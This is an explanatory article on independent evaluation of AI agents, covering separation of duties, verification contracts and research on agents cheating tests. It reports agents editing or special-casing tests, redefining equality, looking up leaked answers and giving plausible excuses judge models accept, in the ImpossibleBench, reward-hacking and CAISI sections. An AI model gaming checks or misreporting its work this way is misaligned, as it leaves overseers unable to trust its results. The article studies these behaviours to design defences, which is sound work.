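# Independent evaluation of AI agents

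## What independence means and why a result depends on it

Independent evaluation of AI agents means testing an agent under conditions it cannot arrange in its own favour. An agent is an AI model together with the software and tools through which it acts. It can search a database, edit files, send messages or move money, often over many steps without a person approving each one. Organisations test agents before using them, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the results feed directly into decisions to deploy an agent, widen its powers or withdraw it. The principle that someone other than the maker should do the checking is far older than AI, and spaceflight, weapons procurement and commercial data processing all have versions of it. The principle is harder to apply to agents because an agent can affect its own test.

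### A refund, and the terms for testing it

In an invented example used throughout, an online shop runs a support agent. A customer asks for a refund on an €80 order she placed 12 days ago. The shop allows refunds within 14 days, but the agent must check the customer's identity first. The agent has four tools (programs it can call), which look up an order, check identity against the customer's account, issue a refund and send a message. An agent that works correctly looks up the order, checks the customer's identity, refunds €80 once and tells her.

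To test the agent, the shop builds a copy of its systems and has a program play the customer. Each attempt produces a transcript of the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' replies. A program called the grader compares the evidence with the criteria and returns a verdict, which is a pass, a fail or a score. The criteria define success, including any thresholds and rules in the grading code. Here they require an identity check before the refund, a single refund and an amount of €80. The test data are the customer's message, the order record and the expected answers. Hidden data are test data that the agent cannot access. An ordinary program can't easily assess some things, such as whether the agent explained the refund clearly, so the shop may use a judge model, which is a language model that assesses the transcript. The evaluator is this whole arrangement, including the people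 who run it. Release authorization is the decision to let the agent serve real customers.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, outlines a test for a refund agent with the same identity requirement. The guide also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end of the attempt. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The refund agent can also write that €80 is on its way without having called the refund tool, and a grader that reads only the message will pass it.

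### Why a pass counts as evidence

The case for keeping an agent away from its own test is an argument about evidence.

1. A pass is evidence that an agent is sound only if a faulty agent would probably have failed the same test.
2. A party that controls the criteria, the test data, the recorded results or the release decision can give a faulty agent a good chance of passing, or can keep its failures from counting.
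3. An agent with tools may hold such control, wherever its tools reach those things.
4. A pass on a test that the agent could have arranged is therefore weak evidence. It stays weak even if the agent left everything alone, because the pass looks the same in both cases.

A refund agent that skips the identity check whenever a customer is in a hurry could still pass an evaluation if it controls part of the process. If it can edit the grading code, it can remove the rule that requires the check. If it has seen the test data, it can check identity only for the test customers. If it writes its own log, the grader may accept a line reading "identity confirmed" even though no check took place. If it decides which attempt goes forward for release, it can keep trying until one passes.

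The last step of the argument is the most open to dispute. A developer may reply that the pass should count in full because the logs show no tampering. That is fair, but the result then depends on the logs, so the developer has to show that the agent could not write to them.

Some arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Suppose that before the test the shop thinks it equally likely that its agent is sound or faulty. A sound agent passes 95% of the time and a faulty one 10%. By Bayes' rule,

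P(sound | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90.

A pass raised the shop's confidence from 50% to 90%. If the faulty agent could force a pass in 60% of attempts and passed 10% of the rest, as before, it would pass 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64% of the time. By the same calculation, a pass would then raise the shop's confidence only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.64), or about 60%, a gain of ten points instead of forty.

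| Attempts in which a faulty agent can force a pass | Faulty agent's overall pass rate | Confidence that the agent is sound, after a pass | Confidence that it is faulty, after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| 30% | 37% | 72% | 93% |
| 60% | 64% | 60% | 88% |
| 90% | 91% | 51% | 64% |

As the forcing rate rises, passes lose their value much faster than fails do. At a rate of 60%, a pass is close to worthless, but after a fail the shop can still be 88% sure that something is wrong.

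Repeating the test helps only if the trick sometimes fails. Suppose 60% of faulty agents can force a pass every time. After three passes in a row, the shop's confidence would be about 59%, compared with more than 99% if no agent could force a pass.

Selective reporting also makes a pass less informative, even when nobody tampers with the test. A faulty agent that passes 10% of honest attempts has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing at least once in ten tries, if the tries are independent. A sound agent will almost certainly pass at least once. If the shop sees only the best of the ten results, and sound and faulty agents were equally likely beforehand, the chance that a passing agent is sound is about 61%. Independence therefore depends on who controls the release of results, as well as who controls the criteria, the data and the records.

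All these figures are invented, and nobody knows a real agent's forcing rate in advance. That is a reason to remove the agent's access outright rather than guess how much to discount each pass.

### Why the argument needs no bad intent

The points above apply even to an agent that does not set out to deceive. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes three ways a coding agent's checks on its own work can fail without malice.

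Tests that aren't independent of the agent can mislead in three ways. First, the agent may be trained on the test score or work towards it. If it revises its program until the visible tests pass, those tests act as its reward. Many more programs pass a handful of tests than meet the full specification, and the agent stops revising when it reaches any of them. Second, the program and its tests may share a misreading. If an agent takes "check identity" to mean "ask for a name", and then writes both the refund procedure and its tests, the procedure will pass even though both are wrong. Third, an agent that understands the task fully and builds the procedure correctly may still test only the cases it thought of, so a later change can break an untested part while every test still passes.

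An agent can also distort a test while it is running. Lu (2026) observes in *Safe AI Evaluation* that ordinary software does not change its strategy partway through a test case, whereas an agent whose first approach fails can replan, try another tool or hand part of the work to another agent. Evaluators often specify the goal but not the method, so the agent is under steady pressure to use any method that succeeds, including ones the evaluators never meant to allow.

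Luck alone can distort a result. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that had started adding a row limit to its database queries, a harmless habit that happened to avoid a defect in the software that ran the test. Once an engineer fixed the defect, much of the model's apparent improvement vanished. This is one anecdote on a software vendor's blog, but the mechanism is plausible. Examining what the agent's actions could affect might have caught the problem, while examining motives would not have.

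### Separation before AI

Separation of duties means that no single party may both carry out and approve the same sensitive action. For example, a clerk who pays out refunds does not also sign off the day's refunds. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney made this rule a basis for computer security in an April 1987 paper. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they complained that earlier work had served the defence establishment's interest in secrecy and neglected the commercial interest in correct data. They proposed combining separation of duties with an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", which allow data to be changed only through approved procedures.

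Software engineers developed a more detailed version of this idea, called independent verification and validation. Verification checks whether a product matches its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need. The main standard is IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, first published in 1986 and now in its current edition as IEEE (2025). Practitioners who work with the standard divide independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, written about the Space Shuttle's flight software, defines each.

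- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools where they can. Where they must share a tool with the developers, they test the tool itself, so that a common tool does not mask an error.
- Managerial independence means that an organisation outside the development effort decides what to examine, by which methods, on what schedule and which findings to pursue.
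- Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, and so cannot starve the work.

NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* keeps all three kinds of independence as its key parameters, and the agency funds and manages the checking separately from the project under review. One kind can't make up for the lack of another. For example, a checker who brings a fresh perspective is of little use if the project manager can tell her to look at something else.

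US weapons testing shows how partial separation between developers and testers can fail. *Strategic Information Generation and Transmission* (Gaier and Marshall, 1999) recounts that the Army and Air Force drew repeated criticism for letting their test agencies report to the organisations that developed new systems. In 1971 the Pentagon ordered the services to set up test commands independent of the developers. In 1983 Congress added a civilian-led office to oversee test plans and report on the results. Government auditors later found that several of the new office's reports copied the services' own documents word for word, so those reports gave Congress no second analysis. In another case, the auditors alleged that Navy testers changed the criteria for a radar jammer after testing had begun, ruling certain software failures irrelevant. The jammer passed, but it would have failed if those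 failures had been counted.

Gaier and Marshall also built a mathematical model in which the party under test chooses how well the test distinguishes good systems from bad ones. They found that overseeing the test's design always leaves the decision-maker better off, while overseeing the reporting may not. The refund calculation similarly shows that even perfectly honest reporting of the verdict adds almost no information if a faulty agent passes nearly as often as a sound one.

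### The three kinds of independence applied to agents

Sion and April adapt this scheme to software agents, with a "builder" that writes a program and a "verifier" that gathers evidence about it. For technical independence, the verifier must not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or working files, and it may run on a different model. For managerial independence, the software loop that runs the builder must not start, configure or stop the verifier. An AI verifier has no budget to protect in the ordinary sense, so Sion and April replace financial independence with independence of incentive, which requires that the verifier's objective not depend on the builder's success. In the refund shop, this means that the judge model works from the tool records instead of the agent's summary, the agent cannot alter the test schedule, and no engineer adjusts the judge to raise the pass rate.

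Their experiment tested the technical part. A builder running Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small Python services, each from a specification of ten requirements, and wrote its own tests as it went. A verifier running the same model in a fresh context wrote further tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. Over five runs, the builder's tests caught 85.1% of the 46 planted faults and the verifier's caught 95.4%.

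Of the faulty programs, 14.9% would have passed the builder's tests and 4.6% the verifier's, a difference that came entirely from separating their contexts. If a program is equally likely to be correct or faulty before testing, and we generously assume that correct programs always pass, then a program that passes the builder's tests is about 87% likely to be correct, and one that passes the verifier's is about 96% likely.

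This is a modest result from a small study. The two sets of tests did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults, and on one of the services they did not differ. The experiment found omissions in the builder's tests. On one service, for instance, the builder tied payment keys to the user, as the specification required, but never tested that it had. The experiment found no gaming or shared misreading, because the builder's own programs were all correct. A verifier from another provider caught no more faults than the builder's tests, but the study used only one pair of models, so its results cannot separate the effect of the provider from that of ability.

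The verifier also made mistakes despite being independent. If its tests had decided whether a program could be released, they would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Most of those blocks came from a defect in the researchers' test software, which reported tests as failing when it had never run them properly. A builder's objections exposed the defect. With it fixed, the tests would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases. Someone has to review disputed findings before they are used to decide a release.

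### What self-testing is good for

Developers may rightly object that agents do better work when they test it themselves. A coding agent that runs its tests finds and fixes errors. A refund agent that rereads the order before paying will sometimes catch a wrong amount. Development teams also benefit from testing their own agents. Anthropic reports that such tests reveal problems before users meet them and let teams adopt new models in days instead of weeks. El Filali and Bedar call this the builder's view of evaluation, in which a sudden drop in the score after a change matters more than the score itself.

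None of this conflicts with the argument for independence. As the table above shows, a fail keeps most of its weight even when the agent has a good deal of control over the test, but a pass does not. Self-testing is mostly a way of finding failures and acting on them, so it can be very useful to the agent's work and still be a poor basis for certifying that work. Sion and April make the same distinction by treating the builder's tests as development artefacts that never count as release evidence on their own. An older edition of the software standard, IEEE (2005), accepts a review of the developer's test results as one way of assessing reused software, but lists among the drawbacks that such a review is "not a totally independent analysis".

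### Degrees of independence

The National Academies describe four arrangements in use, from strong separation to almost none. In the "classical" form, a team outside the developer's organisation reports to a part of the customer's organisation that is not directly involved in the development. In the "modified" form, separate companies do the building and the checking, but the same lead organisation directs and funds both companies. In the "internal" form, one company builds and checks under different managers. In the "embedded" form, the checkers work beside the developers with the same manager and checklists, and any remaining independence depends on the checkers' personal integrity.

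The US Air Force told the Academies' committee that the further its checkers were from the development team, the longer their findings took to arrive. One compromise is for the developer to do the testing and an independent party to verify that the developer carried out its test plan and that the evidence is sound. Aerospace Corporation's *Independent Verification of Assessment Plans and Evidence* sets out a security control of this kind, with guidance for space missions. The control leaves each organisation to define what counts as independent.

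The weakest arrangement is for an agent to review its own work within the same conversation. Reviewing the work in a fresh context removes the shared reasoning. Using a different model may also remove some shared habits, though two models can still make the same mistake. A separate team with its own test data and records provides more separation, and an outside organisation can remove the developer's control of the budget. These options can't be ranked in a single order. A model from a rival company is no safeguard if the agent's own software decides when to call it, and a plain program that the agent cannot edit may serve better. How much separation is needed depends on how much harm a wrong pass would do. A shop can accept an automated check on €80 refunds but would want more separation before letting the agent refund €8,000.

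Published descriptions of agents seldom give enough detail to place them on any such scale. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public artifacts: 46 research papers and 17 other documents, mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They counted an artifact as clearly showing an independent validator only if it gave evidence that the checker was separate from the component that acted, or that the checker used meaningfully different evidence. Calling the same model again did not automatically qualify. Four of the 63 met this standard. The evidence was partial in 36 and unclear in 20, independence was visibly absent in two, and the question did not apply to one. By contrast, 40 artifacts clearly showed which tools the agent used, and 37 clearly showed how the system recorded its actions.

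One researcher did the main coding, and the authors chose documents rich in technical detail instead of drawing a random sample. The count covers only public descriptions, so some of these systems may have independent checks that their makers never described, but a reader who has only the document cannot tell how much to trust a reported pass. Shi and DiFranzo want public documentation to state who or what does the checking, what evidence the checker receives, how that evidence differs from the agent's own, and what happens when the check fails. For the refund agent, the shop could do this in two sentences: "A grader that the agent cannot edit reads the payment database and the identity service's records, and ignores the agent's summary. If either record is wrong, we do not release the agent."

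## Control of the criteria

The criteria determine what counts as a pass, so a party that controls them can turn a failure into a pass without improving the work. They usually exist both as a written document and as grading code, which turns the document into rules a computer can apply. For the refund shop, the document is a policy, and the grading code contains rules such as "exactly one refund, of €80". For an agent that writes software, the document is a specification, and the grading code is a set of tests that each run the program on some input and compare the output with an expected answer.

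An agent can control the criteria in three ways. It can write the tests itself. It can alter tests that someone else wrote, for instance by deleting one that its work fails. Or it can finish the work and then interpret an unclear instruction in whichever way makes the work acceptable. For example, if the policy allows refunds "within 14 days" and the agent has paid one after 18 days, it can then interpret the limit as 14 working days.

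Exploiting a weak criterion is a separate problem, because the agent does not control the criterion. Suppose the shop's only test checks that a certain order produces an €80 refund. A program that refunds €80 on every order will pass, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the test. *SpecBench* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which an agent asked for a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that had memorised the test inputs. The two problems need different remedies. Locking the test files stops an agent from editing them but does not fix a test that checks too little. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) therefore looks for edited test files and also runs extra tests that the agent has not seen.

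### How code and tests can agree and both be wrong

Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to write its refund procedure. The specification reads: "Refund an order if the customer asks within 14 days of delivery."

1. The agent misreads the sentence and counts the 14 days from the date of the order.
2. It writes code that compares the date of the request with the date of the order.
3. It writes tests. Each test needs an expected answer, which the agent works out from the same misreading.
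4. It runs the tests, they all pass, and it reports that the work is finished.

| Ordered | Delivered | What the code does | What the agent's test expects | What the specification requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days ago | 8 days ago | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| 17 days ago | 12 days ago | Refuse | Refuse | Refund |
| 30 days ago | 25 days ago | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The customer in the second row is entitled to her money, but the test passes only if the code refuses to pay her. If an engineer later corrects the code, the test will fail and the correction will look like a new fault. Writing more tests from the same reading won't help, because they check the code against the agent's reading of the specification and can't show that the reading is wrong.

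In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how far faulty code misleads the model that tests it. They collected wrong solutions to Python problems from five language models and kept the one for each problem whose fault was hardest to expose. When the models wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, the tests caught about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone caught 25%.

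Telling the models to reason step by step did not close the gap, and neither did writing more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when told to check its own work, but still caught fewer faults than it did from the description alone. The problem seems to be the tests' expected answers. In many cases, tests written from the description triggered the faulty behaviour less often than tests written after seeing the code, yet caught more faults. A model that has seen the code probably copies the code's answer into the test, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure this directly.

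Even a 25% detection rate is poor. A faulty program of this kind would pass the tests 86% of the time in the shared conversation and 75% of the time in the fresh one. If correct and faulty programs are equally likely beforehand and correct ones always pass, a pass raises confidence that a program is correct from 50% to only 54% and 57%, respectively. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly found that the corrected tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even with explicit specifications and inputs already known to trigger them. Sion and April had much better results, probably because they used a stronger model, more precise specifications and planted faults that were easier to find.

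Wrong tests can also spoil correct code, since an agent that keeps revising until every test passes will revise the correct parts too. *BACE* (2026) reports on AgentCoder, a system in which one agent writes tests and another repairs the program to satisfy them. With the model GPT-OSS-120b, AgentCoder did worse than the model did when asked directly for the program.

### Tests the agent was told not to change

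A pass does not normally show whether an agent solved the problem or got around the test. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed that doubt by making honest passes impossible. They took tasks from SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real open-source software, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version they changed one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, and in the "conflicting" version they added a test that contradicted an existing one. For the 349 SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that the original, correct repair now failed.

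The agents could read and edit the test files, but they were instructed to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that obeyed would score zero, so the pass rate is a cheating rate. The headline rates were 76% for GPT-5 (on the one-off SWE-bench tasks), 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Agents cheated far less on the short problems, with GPT-5 at 2.9% on the one-off version.

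Some of these passes came from controlling the criteria, and others from exploiting criteria that stayed fixed. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that counted calls and returned something different the second time. Some of their solutions fall between the two categories. In one, GPT-5 had to make a single value equal two different strings, so it defined a kind of object that counts as equal to any string. This left the test file unchanged but made its comparison use the agent's own definition of "equal".

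Hiding the tests from agents cut cheating to near zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from cheating by editing the tests, which mattered most for models such as Opus 4.1 that relied on editing. Agents could still write code for particular tests or redefine "equal". Zhong and colleagues recommend either hiding the tests or making them read-only. A team can also do both, giving the agent some read-only tests to work against and hiding others.

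Instructions are less reliable protection. On the conflicting short problems, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest wording. On the SWE-bench tasks, the strict wording reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%.

The experiment shows what agents do when the criteria are wrong and the agents can change or evade them. This can happen in practice because people write wrong tests by accident. The figures do not measure the share of ordinary passes that are dishonest. Most real tasks have an honest solution, and an agent that can find it has less reason to cheat.

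### Instructions reinterpreted after the work

Reinterpreted instructions can be harder to detect than an edited test, because the agent may leave only a plausible explanation instead of a changed test file. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a database program use the new option names "database" and "password" instead of the outdated "db" and "passwd". It first wrote a correct version that preferred the new names. When this version failed the benchmark's altered test, the agent changed it to prefer the old names and described the change as backward compatibility. A judge model, Claude Opus 4, read the transcript and accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

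Which it was makes little difference to the evaluator. If nobody had written down which name takes priority, either order would be defensible, and the agent would in effect have chosen the criterion after seeing which one it could meet. Judge models are a weak defence against this. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% of the cheating and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%, and the cases they missed included explanations like this one.

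### Newer models

The models in *ImpossibleBench* are now more than a year old. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reviews more recent evidence. Reward hacking means pursuing a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It includes everything described above, as well as finding leaked answers, which concerns the test data.

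Rogero concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, and that blocking one method often leads them to try another. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another benchmark in the review, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Polite requests did little to prevent cheating in METR's 2025 tests. A model cheated in 80% of attempts without any special instruction and in 95% when asked to use only the methods the designer probably intended.

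Evidence is mixed on whether newer and more capable models cheat more often. Cursor, which makes a code editor, found far more cheating in newer models than in older ones, although GPT models did not show the same rise. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. *SpecBench*, by contrast, found that smaller models had a wider gap between their scores on tests they could see and tests they could not. METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated on the same software tasks.

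The studies probably disagree in part because they measured different things. Cursor measured how far scores fell when agents could no longer look up answers. SpecBench measured the gap between results on visible and hidden tests, which an honest but incomplete program also widens. *ImpossibleBench* counted passes on tasks with no honest solution. A company therefore can't infer from a model's age or ability how often it will tamper with tests. Rogero reports broad agreement that making tests and environments harder to exploit reduces cheating, but also reports that no known remedy keeps working as models improve.

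### Approving and freezing the criteria first

Sion and April propose settling the criteria before there is any work to judge. Their central document, which they call a Verification Contract, lists for each requirement the claims that must hold and the evidence needed to support them. For the refund procedure, one entry might read:

- **Requirement:** refund an order if the customer asks within 14 days of delivery.
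- **Claims:** a request on day 14 succeeds, a request on day 15 fails, and repeating a request never produces a second refund.
- **Evidence:** tests on both sides of the deadline, and repeated requests after a lost connection.
- **Open question:** if the order arrives in two parcels, which delivery starts the 14 days?

A person answers the open question and approves the contract. An independent verifier then derives tests from the specification, the contract and the program's public interface, without seeing the code. Only after freezing these tests may it read the code and add others aimed at weak points. When a test fails, the builder receives the input, the result and the claim that the result violates, but never the test itself. The builder's own tests remain a development aid.

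Freezing the tests requires a technical safeguard as well as a promise. The shop can store them where the agent has no write access and record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. The grader then runs the stored copy. Sion and April similarly registered their hypotheses and the hashes of every frozen file before their study's main experiment.

The main evidence for writing tests before seeing the code comes from Konstantinou and colleagues' study, in which the code was faulty and reading it did harm. Sion and April's results are less clear. In their study, a verifier that worked only from the specification caught 90.6% of the planted faults, and one that had the code from the start caught 93.7%, but the builder's programs were all correct, so reading them could not mislead the verifier. Since the shop doesn't know in advance whether the code is faulty,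 it is safer to write tests from the specification first and read the code afterwards. In Sion and April's study, that combination caught more faults than either approach alone.

Starting from the specification also exposed ambiguities early. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one specification, including whether an empty payment key was valid. Verifiers that ran on the builder's model and started from the specification flagged the payment key question in 8 of 10 runs. The builder did not flag it, nor did a verifier that started with the code. A verifier from another provider also missed it, even though it started from the specification.

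The contract itself remains untested, because the verifiers in the study received the specification directly. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) also acknowledges that a human still has to get the specification right. A contract that repeated the misreading about delivery dates would make that mistake part of the fixed criteria.

### Work that only the agent understands

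Some work is hard to specify in advance. Suppose the shop asks an agent to find a new way of detecting refund fraud. After studying a million orders, the agent may be the only party that knows which patterns exist and what detection rate is achievable. A standard the shop wrote beforehand could be trivial or impossible to meet, so it seems the agent has to set the standard itself.

The agent can propose a standard, as long as another party approves and freezes it before the attempt that counts. Sion and April allow an AI to draft the contract, but assign the drafting to the verifier's side. Where only the acting agent knows enough to propose a standard, the work can proceed in two stages. The agent first explores freely and changes its measures as it learns, and nothing from this stage counts as a pass. It then proposes a standard, such as "flag at least 70% of known fraudulent refunds and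 no more than 1% of honest ones". Another party reviews and freezes the standard, and the agent makes a new attempt on orders it has never seen.

Someone who understands less than the agent may approve its proposed standard without proper scrutiny, but they can test a standard even if they couldn't have invented it. Sion and April check the strength of their tests by introducing small faults into a program and counting how many the tests catch. The shop can check the fraud standard in a similar way, by scoring a detector that flags orders at random, one that flags nothing, and one that flags every customer from a single town. If any of them passes, the standard is too weak. The shop can also add requirements of its own that need no knowledge of fraud patterns, such as a limit on how many honest customers wait more than a day for their money.

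These checks won't reveal a consideration that nobody thought of. If only the agent can judge whether the standard captures the goal, a pass shows the shop that the agent met a fixed standard, but the shop has only the agent's word that the standard was the right one. The shop should record that claim as unverified and start with small refunds.

### When a frozen criterion is wrong

Frozen criteria will sometimes be wrong, and the agent may be the first to notice. In another *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed the fault it had been given, ran the official tests and found one that made no sense. It wrote a short script that confirmed the test was mistaken. Despite instructions to stop and leave the tests alone, it then reversed the test and reported the change in its summary. The agent was right about the test, but an evaluator that allows such changes has no protection against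 an agent that is mistaken.

A better arrangement gives the agent a way to object. Zhong and colleagues let agents end an attempt by flagging the task for a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the ordinary tasks fell slightly. A flagged attempt should count as neither a pass nor a fail until someone resolves the objection; otherwise, agents could avoid failing by flagging every hard task.

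The reviewer who resolves a dispute over a check needs to be strict, because removing failed checks makes a pass much weaker evidence that the agent is sound. Suppose an agent must pass 20 checks, and a faulty agent has an independent 10% chance of failing each one. The faulty agent passes all 20 about 12% of the time. If the evaluator drops one failed check on request, it passes 39% of the time, and if the evaluator drops two, 68%. If sound and faulty agents are equally common and sound ones always pass, the probability that a passing agent is sound falls from 89% to 72% with one check dropped and to 60% with two. The reviewer should therefore compare the disputed check with the specification without knowing whether removing it would let the agent pass.

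If the check is wrong, the shop should correct it, give the criteria a new version number and rerun every agent it is comparing, including those that failed earlier. It should also keep the old results. Sion and April did this when they found that their software had wrongly failed valid tests. They reported the results as registered and published the corrected scores separately, so readers could see that the main finding did not depend on the correction.

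Some disputed checks go beyond the specification instead of contradicting it. Two correct programs in the study failed because tests required passwords with characters that the computer could not encode, a case the specification had left open. In such cases the shop must decide what it wants before it writes a new test. An error can also favour the agent, for example if the shop's tests never covered orders delivered late. Nobody on the agent's side has a reason to object to such an error, so the shop has to look for it. When it finds one, it should withdraw the earlier pass and test again.

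## Control of the test data

Good criteria are useless if the agent already has the answers. Suppose the shop tests its support agent on 200 refund requests, each with an order record and an expected outcome. If the agent has the list of outcomes, it can pass by copying them even if it is faulty, so the shop learns nothing from a pass. With hidden data, the agent has to work out each outcome from the order and the policy, which is the ability the shop wants to measure.

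An agent that copies an answer may still be able to work it out unaided. BrowseComp's 1,266 questions test how well an agent finds obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* reports that an improved search of the records turned up 11 questions that the model had answered by unintended means. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, and the model got 8 right. The *Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card* reports 5 out of 11 in the same exercise. The corrections barely changed the overall scores (from 86.81% to 86.57% for Opus), but Anthropic had to rerun the questions to learn which of the 11 answers each model could find unaided.

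### How answers reach an agent

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web. If a test and its answers are in that text, the model may simply recall them, a problem known as training contamination. Writing new test cases after the model's training has ended prevents this. The model can still see the new cases later, for example if the shop asks a coding agent to improve the support agent's instructions and the coding agent adds failed test cases to those instructions as examples.

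New cases don't stop an agent from finding answers during the test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the American government, uses the term "solution contamination" when an agent gets information that it would not have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. In many SWE-bench Verified tests, for instance, an agent must repair a fault that programmers fixed years ago, so the current version of the software contains the repair. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install the software they needed. OpenAI's o3 used it to download the latest version of the function it was supposed to fix, which an engineer facing the original fault could not have done.

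Agents can score much higher when they are able to look up the answers. According to CAISI's *Background*, Scale AI, a company that also tests models, caught agents finding benchmark answers on the web. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

Even without internet access, an agent can find the answers if they are already on its machine. Some SWE-bench tasks came with the project's full history of changes, including changes made after the fault. CAISI found that it had left one task's solution in a configuration file that agents could read. The refund shop could easily make the same mistake by copying its real order database for the test. The copy may include the refunds that staff paid, so the agent could read the right outcome from the customer's account.

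### CAISI's search of its own logs

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman published the results of a search for cheating in CAISI's past evaluations. They count an attempt as cheating, regardless of the agent's intentions, if the agent solves the task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluators built it. Their categories include solution contamination and grader gaming, in which an agent exploits a weak criterion.

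| Benchmark | Task | How agents cheated | Category | Minimum share of logs with a pass by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by solving a security puzzle | Looked up published solutions | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a fault in real software | Read a later version of the software | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a fault in real software | Disabled checks or wrote code for particular tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
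| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Exploit a specified software vulnerability | Crashed the target server by other means | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

CAISI found these cases by giving reviewer models a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, as described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating. The models may have missed some cases, so the rates are lower bounds. The rates also come from logs that CAISI had collected for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts on each benchmark.

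The highest rate came from CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which includes tasks that nobody outside CAISI has seen. Keeping those tasks private couldn't make up for a loose grading criterion. The grader checked only that the server had gone down or changed in a certain way, so agents didn't need to see the tasks in advance to satisfy it.

A low average rate of grader gaming can also hide important differences between models and benchmarks. All five cases on SWE-bench came from a single model, o4-mini, and raised its score by about one percentage point over the 498 tasks. On CVE-Bench, which had only 15 tasks, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks. With so few tasks, a model that used a loophole can easily rank above one that attempted the real problem.

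Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. Agents also edited SWE-bench's test files, which o4-mini did on eight tasks, but the scoring software restores those files before grading. The low rates of successful cheating therefore reflect CAISI's safeguards as well as the agents' behaviour. The models tested date from 2025 and earlier.

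### Locking the data and the grader

CAISI's safeguards were already in place when it collected its logs. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) switched safeguards on and off to see what each prevented. Their agents had to improve a machine-learning model, and the folder they worked in also contained the grading script and the held-out data (test examples reserved for measuring the finished model). The three tasks were predicting credit risk from tables of customer data, sorting small photographs into categories, and deciding whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative opinion.

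Each attempt ran in a fresh copy of the folder. The agent proposed code edits, and a program applied them, trained the model and computed its score. Software logged which files the training code opened. Atinafu and Cohen compared the score reported in the agent's folder with one from a reference grader under four access regimes. When the grader was locked, they ran the reference grader from a clean copy outside the folder.

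| Regime | Can the agent's edits change the score's calculation? | Can training code read the held-out data? | Scripted attacks that succeeded | Ordinary runs with a false score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | Yes | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| Grader locked | No | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Data locked | Yes | No | 100% | 50% |
| Both locked | No | No | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacks were programs written to tamper with the grader and read the held-out data. When only the grader or only the data was locked, the attack on the other still worked every time. The design nearly guarantees this result, so we learn more about the locks than about agents from it. But it does show that neither lock can replace the other. If the refund shop makes its grading code read-only but leaves the expected outcomes in a readable file, the agent can still copy them.

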